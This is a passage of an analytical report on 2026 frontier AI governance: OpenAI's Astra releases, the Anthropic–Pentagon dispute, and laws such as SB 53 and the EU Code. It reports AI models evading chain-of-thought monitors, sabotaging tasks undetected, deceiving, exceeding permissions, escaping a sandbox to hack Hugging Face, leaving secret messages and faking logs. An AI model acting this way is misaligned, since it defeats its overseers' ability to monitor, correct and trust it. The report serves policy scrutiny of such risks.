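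OpenAI had also lost some of its ability to monitor Astra. The company's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Astra can solve more problems without writing out its steps, and it is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When researchers instructed it to sabotage a task, it could sometimes do so undetected. OpenAI disclosed these findings on the day of release and said they came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend because monitoring had no good substitute.

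OpenAI therefore had stronger evidence that it could limit misuse of Astra than that Astra would not misbehave on its own. Outside attackers had tested the defences against misuse, while the alignment results came mostly from tests the model could recognise as tests. Six days after the release began, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. This limitation also applied when the company decided to release Astra.

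Transformer called the launch irresponsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at the launch event that the company would "withhold scaling" if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level. He did not give a figure, so outsiders cannot hold OpenAI to the promise.

### Anthropic's case against pausing

Anthropic, which had dropped its pause commitment in February, argued in the same weeks that it did not need to pause. On August 14 it said that its most capable models could continue if it followed the safeguards in its new Risk Report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this reversed the companies' roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious one.

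Anthropic's position is reasonable in principle, because a pause is useful only if the company lacks something it needs to work safely. But the position holds only if the safeguards are running. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months on platforms that contractors used. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after someone gave them internet access by mistake. Having just found these errors, Anthropic has less reason to assume that its written safeguards match what happens in practice.

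OpenAI's slowdown may have helped it compete for researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left the company, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, a company that ignores safety worries risks losing people it needs to build its next model.

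### Whether the framework or the market set the pace

On one view, the framework worked. OpenAI had defined the danger years earlier, announced within a day that it could not rule the danger out, and accepted both the Critical rating and the burden of new safeguards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. She argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, instead of agreeing to a fixed delay.

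A more sceptical view is that rivals and a planned share sale kept the delay short, and some evidence supports it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Constellation Research wrote that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases, and TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* shows how the company used the launch to claim the lead. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI had also said early in August that it would eventually release Astra, before it had finished deciding how dangerous the model was.

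None of this shows why OpenAI chose September 3, and no published message links the date to a competitor or to investors. A share sale could even have been a reason to wait longer, because a second attack like the one on Hugging Face would have frightened buyers. Altman told Fox Business that the model took a while because of the company's safety standard (*OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*).

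The timing is hard to judge because OpenAI has not shown what the extra weeks achieved. In its September 1 announcement, it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with the Astra of early August. The comparison shows that Astra beat the older model in many tests, but not which problem made Astra unfit for release on August 7 and was gone by September. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leaders agreed, but the full report they relied on is not public.

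There is therefore good evidence that the framework affected how OpenAI released Astra, especially who could use its strongest hacking functions. The evidence is much weaker on whether the framework, the July incident or the market determined how long the public had to wait. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on both "market pressures" and how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. Even people at OpenAI would have found it hard to separate those two factors in Astra's case, since uncertain test results leave more room for commercial judgement.

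OpenAI also announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, saying it needed rules that covered training as well as release and better reflected what future models could do. This suggests stricter rules in some areas. Anthropic, however, had reworded one of its thresholds shortly before its models might have met it. OpenAI at least applied the existing definition of Critical to Astra first. The new framework should be judged by whether a model as capable as Astra would still need the same protections.

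### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception. It also did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its permissions. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), the model would continue with a task without asking the user, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

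OpenAI held the model back although a rival was attracting its users, which is some evidence against the view that competition always outweighs caution. Reece, a software developer, expected the decision to disappoint customers who had been tempted by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which was cheap and nearly as good as Fable.

Yet this model was easier to hold back than the original Astra. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it gave up only an improvement, rather than its whole claim to the lead. Customers would also have noticed the fault, because a business that gives an agent access to its files and accounts does not want it to exceed its instructions or misreport what it has done. Holding the model back was therefore right for both safety and product quality. By contrast, a model that helps a stranger hack someone else may still satisfy the customer who pays for it.

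Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford University, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem.

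### Keeping a model inside the company

Companies use unreleased models to write code and do research, so a model restricted to staff is still switched on inside the company. OpenAI's models were in internal testing when they attacked Hugging Face, which shows that a model can do damage before it is released.

Internal use also lets a company hold back a model and still compete. It loses the revenue from selling the model, but can still use it to build the next one. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model produced solutions to hundreds of other math problems. A company whose unreleased models can do such work has a strong reason to keep running them, and competitors who see the results have a reason to do the same.

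By November, many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, bases this on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the monitors or falsified it. Some employees thought the problems were solvable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

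Employees who knew the possible consequences of a release told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so it is unclear from Mills's report what share of staff agree. But some employees have raised similar concerns under their own names. In September, the head of Anthropic's alignment work publicly quoted a warning by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

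An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman had also publicly praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on development. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company disputed what the employees said about the models.

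Both companies are discussing whether to keep their most powerful models for internal use and sell only products built with the models' help. This would keep the models away from criminals, but the staff and executives who gain most from using them would still have access, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice a problem. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI now runs alignment tests on Astra models before its own staff may use them as coding agents, and limits staff access at first, much as it does with the public.

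## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic lift its limits on military use

In February 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. This time the pressure to loosen restrictions came from a customer, which could threaten to leave because other companies sold similar models.

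### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had willingly supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

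In autumn 2025, during talks about a new use of Claude on a Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Amodei explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to using today's models in fully autonomous weapons because he considered them too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and thought they might one day be critical to national defence.

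He objected to surveillance that the law allows. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have prevented this.

### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic published the safety policy that dropped its pause commitment. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. This is clearer evidence of competitive pressure than most of the earlier cases, because the person demanding looser limits pointed to the company's rivals.

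Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to lift the limits. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first threat and Claude as essential to it in the second.

Anthropic refused to lift the limits on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems because someone might sabotage or manipulate its products. Amodei had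 said the government had never applied this label to an American company.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published the main clauses of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's limits, as the court record and Amodei's statement describe them, compare as follows:

| Subject | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broad national security use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety protocols |
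| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; from March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit at issue | The model may not take over decisions that the same rules reserve for a person |
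| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, filters that OpenAI runs, cloud-only access and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than OpenAI's. OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule already requires human control, so it adds little if the Pentagon's policy permits a weapon to operate without it. The contract also cites a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons but does not forbid them.

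OpenAI's surveillance terms are closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI's original clause relied on existing law, which did not rule out buying personal records. The March 2 amendment closes much of that gap by explicitly including commercially acquired data. It also covers deliberate tracking of individual Americans, whereas Anthropic's limit dealt with mass surveillance. However, the amendment forbids only intentional surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

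OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's because OpenAI can enforce it. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud on its own terms, with filters it can update, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. The point about enforcement is good, since the California court found that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor technically prevent a forbidden use. The point about weapons is weaker, because a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud. The published clauses don't settle what happens if OpenAI's filters block something the Pentagon considers lawful.

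OpenAI also claims that later changes in law or policy cannot loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published text supports this claim for the weapons directive, which it identifies by date. The text also names several surveillance laws, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but the published clauses do not tie the contract to the current versions of those laws.

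Axios reported that critics thought OpenAI's agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just replaced his company. Anthropic had also rejected a late compromise from the Pentagon because, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), its "legalese" would let the military disregard the safeguards at will. OpenAI's agreement was a different text, but its weapons clause is open to a similar complaint.

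OpenAI said it had previously stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready, and that it now wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies. It asked the government to offer every company the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation. OpenAI gave up little by doing this, but it would have had no reason to do it if it had only wanted to take a rival's customer.

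### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, one from 2018 and one older, which sent its challenges to different courts. On March 26 the California court temporarily blocked the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older law. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained" financial risk and did not want judges managing the military's AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

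On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand and misused the older law. The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

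The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but did not accept that it could punish one for its views.

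On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about using Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

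The majority rejected the retaliation claim. It reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without being penalised for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the action.

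The wording of the laws may explain part of the disagreement. The older law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the 2018 law refers to "any person" and includes attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product. But the courts also read the facts differently. The California court found that one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. It also found that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the overseas operation.

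The timing can't show why the government acted, because Amodei's refusal was both a contract decision and a public statement. In his memo, Michael gives both the contract terms and the press campaign as reasons. It is therefore hard to accept the majority's conclusion that Anthropic's speech played no causal part, though the Pentagon might have excluded the company anyway.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to it, because it had reversed rulings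 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain in the meantime.

### What the refusal cost and gained Anthropic

The $200 million agreement was small for Anthropic. At the company's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, it equals little more than one day's revenue.

The threat to its other business was larger. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was asking the court for protection, and the March injunction prevented much of the damage. But more than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's actions. One partner, with a contract worth millions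 of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

By September 10, the Pentagon had already moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. The appeals ruling then put more pressure on contractors. Lawyers advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

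The refusal brought Anthropic a burst of app downloads. The company's later growth and successful share sale show that it could withstand the dispute, but they don't show that the refusal helped. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. That suggests the refusal won respect among people the company might want to hire, though the brief is weak evidence that they would join.

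Anthropic also kept some bargaining power because the government wanted its Mythos model. In April, weeks after the designation, the company discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and journalists reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using it.

Other companies may still conclude that refusing would lose them money. In the two-company game, L was the expected penalty for offering a risky feature, but here the government penalised a company for withholding one. If that penalty is P, a company whose rival withholds earns 10 − P by withholding too and 14 − L by offering, so withholding is better only when L exceeds 4 + P. The expected penalty from laws and lawsuits that punish unsafe releases would have to exceed the extra profit from offering the feature plus the government's penalty for refusing.

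### Whether one company's refusal protects anyone

The case against refusing is that the Pentagon bought AI from other companies instead. Anthropic's limits once applied to most or all of the Pentagon's classified AI work, and within seven months they applied to almost none of it. A company that keeps working with the military can also warn it where the models fail and push for better rules. If OpenAI's terms are weaker than a compromise Anthropic could have reached, the refusal may have left people less protected.

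The effect of one company's refusal depends on what the other suppliers do. Suppose three other companies could provide the same service, and each has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others. A fourth company's refusal then blocks the use only if all three also refuse, a 12.5% chance. If each has an 80% chance of refusing, that rises to 51%. A refusal therefore achieves much more if it makes other companies more likely to refuse or to demand better terms.

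There is some evidence that Anthropic's refusal influenced OpenAI's contract. On February 26, Amodei cited the purchase of personal records to explain why a promise of lawful use was not enough. OpenAI's first published clauses, from February 28, did not mention such records, but its amendment two days later did. OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles clear, and criticism of its own deal may have mattered more than Anthropic's objection. But Anthropic had already drawn public attention to the gap. A refusal can also delay a use it fails to stop, because replacing a supplier takes time.

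The government's best argument is that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights, because they answer to voters, who cannot remove the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. As a practical example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, which could be dangerous in an emergency.

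Anthropic's best answer is that declining to sell a service is different from controlling the military. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth's own argument supports this answer, because a company cannot hold a veto over a customer with many other vendors. But Anthropic's limits also protect other people less when the Pentagon can easily replace the company.

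According to DW, the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two limits would hardly have restricted it in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who interprets them. But Amodei's complaint about purchased data concerned the law itself. Congress could restrict the government's use of that data, and the limit would apply whichever company supplied the model.

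## Laws and lawsuits that raise the cost of an unsafe release

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon bought from its rivals. A law avoids that problem because it applies to every supplier. But in the two-company game, a penalty changes what companies do only if both expect to pay it and it exceeds what they gain from the risky feature. California, New York and the European Union have set penalties for frontier developers, though some are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Lawsuits that families brought against chatbot companies under much older laws have so far been followed by clearer product changes than these penalties have.

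### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading control.

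A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A system card meets this requirement. When Google upgraded Deep Think in February, the test results came out a week after the launch. If the upgrade counted as a new or substantially modified model, Google was required to publish a summary by launch day. But each developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial, so Google helped define when the requirement applies to it.

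After release, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports stay out of public records, though the office must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

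The law forbids developers to silence or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who makes a report monthly updates. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who reports a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

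Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amendments also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

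The EU AI Act applies to smaller models than SB 53 does, because it presumes that a model trained with 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Since August 2, 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. In July 2025, outside experts completed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

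A company that signs the safety chapter gives the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework and then a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The office therefore receives the reasoning behind a release and can ask for more, whereas in California a company publishes summaries.

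| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
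| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | General state labour law | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only four months ago, which is little time for a case. Its separate investigation of X over Grok began in January and was still open in December.

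### Whether a rival's model can excuse a risk

These laws treat marginal risk differently than most of the companies' own frameworks do. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the kind of large general model these companies sell. A developer can therefore cite a library book to argue that its model's output falls outside the law, but it can't cite a rival's chatbot, even if several companies have loosened their filters in turn.

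When a company analyses its own model under the EU Code, it may consider what other models on the market can do. It may also test the model less thoroughly and skip outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not foresee any new way it could cause serious harm. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The company must also know enough about how the reference model works and what safeguards it has.

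The last condition makes a competitor's closed model hard to use, because rivals rarely share such details, so a company will mostly compare a model with its own earlier ones. The test is also stricter than OpenAI's clause about rivals, which lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival's careless release. Its main weakness is the exception for models already on sale in July 2025, which nobody had assessed under the Code. That exception matters less each year as frontier models surpass those older ones.

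### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 was written with this sort of loss of control in mind, but a state official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

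The exclusion in California's AI law applies only to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore wrong to report that the law expressly excludes the type of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. About two weeks after the official spoke, METR published its finding that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state could still have argued that this deception did not make a catastrophe more likely, but the case for a report was stronger than it appeared at the hearing.

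Such an event fits more easily under the Code of Practice. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is injured.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could break out of, and for weeks missed signs that they had. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation with blog posts and redacted messages, according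 to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

The caption of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still come into the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. Under the older laws, unlike SB 53, a judge can order a company to change how it works. An order that restricted how OpenAI tests its models could delay every later release, which would cost far more than a few million dollars.

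Bonta blames a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. That could describe a company chasing rivals or one that simply wants to grow. The court doesn't need to decide which, but the suit may bring out internal messages that show the company's motive.

### How much the fines would cost

Critics of SB 53 have compared its maximum fine, $1 million, with the companies' revenue. At $20 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's reported rate in early 2026, a company takes in that much about every 26 minutes. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17.0 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes. The figures below use that rate for Anthropic and the $50 billion a year reported for OpenAI in November.

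| Maximum fine | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation ($1 million) | 8 minutes of revenue | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation ($3 million) | 23 minutes | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of a year's revenue | 11 days (about $2.0 billion) | 11 days ($1.5 billion) |

SB 53's penalty applies per violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. If a court treated each day of a month-long breach as a separate violation, the fine could reach $30 million, or about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

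The EU's limit favours fast-growing companies, even though it looks much more serious, because it is a percentage of the previous financial year's revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times what it was a year earlier, so it earned at most about $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. If it earned that much in every quarter of 2025, a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $170 million, less than one day of its current revenue. The limit will catch up with revenue once growth slows.

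Suppose that skipping a safety step lets Anthropic release a model a week early and adds only 1% to its revenue for that week, or about $13 million. A single SB 53 fine would not deter the early release even if the fine were certain, because the state would need to win more than a dozen such fines to cancel the gain. A $2.0 billion fine would deter it if the chance of paying exceeded 0.65%, and a $170 million fine would if the chance exceeded 7.6%. The 1% is invented, and the real gain could easily be larger.

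Besides facing a fine, a company that a court has found in breach of its own safety framework will have a harder time with customers, insurers and juries. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", Fortune (2026) reported. Even a company indifferent to a fine worth 11 minutes of its revenue would not want to lose such a case, especially before a share sale.

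### When a company writes the rules it must follow

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide most of their content. A company that writes a demanding framework therefore runs a greater risk of a penalty than a rival that writes a vague one.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with it, since its requirements were easy to meet. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, it changed only the voluntary policy.

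Anthropic has a reasonable defence. If every sentence of the Responsible Scaling Policy could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably remove the ambitious goals and frank admissions that make it useful. Williams and Freund also note that the voluntary Risk Reports contain broadly the information that SB 53 expects in the quarterly summaries, and Anthropic publishes the reports while the state keeps the summaries confidential. A single document would not have preserved the pause commitment either, because SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change but not to get the state's approval.

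SB 53 also forbids a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic can therefore weaken its voluntary policy but can't lie about whether it is following that policy.

Gallagher sees three gaps in these laws: weak minimum standards for what a framework must contain, no independent check that a company followed it, and nothing to stop a company from loosening it. Dean Ball thinks AI changes too quickly for legislators to set the standards. He wants technologists to lead, and thinks SB 53's open wording is arguably a strength.

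SB 53's history partly supports Ball. Its most specific part, the definition of an incident, did not cover the biggest loss of control in the law's first year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. The law provides for yearly recommendations on updating only its definitions of a frontier model and its developers, so the definition of an incident will stay the same until the legislature amends it.

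But this is an argument against writing technical details into a statute, and it doesn't show that the companies should fill them in. Bauer-Kahan said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A regulator could update the details without a new law or the companies' permission. New York has moved in that direction by letting its Department of Financial Services make rules, and the department's choices next year will show whether that is quicker.

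### Auditors and licensed private regulators

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required leading AI companies to undergo a yearly outside audit and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then wrote SB 53 without either requirement. He told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

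After that attack, legislators returned to the idea. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The state has until January 1, 2029 to set up the register, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills this time. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were settled.

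Newsom's administration went further in November, with recommendations that would have the state, not the companies, set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would undergo independent testing during training and development as well as at release. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit how far companies let AI design its own successors. On the first day of the new legislative session, legislators introduced bills on several of these subjects. One, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

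An on-site auditor could have checked which model was running under Deep Think, but what an auditor can examine depends on the terms of access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack but limited them to 18 days of events, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly. A legal right of access would remove the company's power to set such limits.

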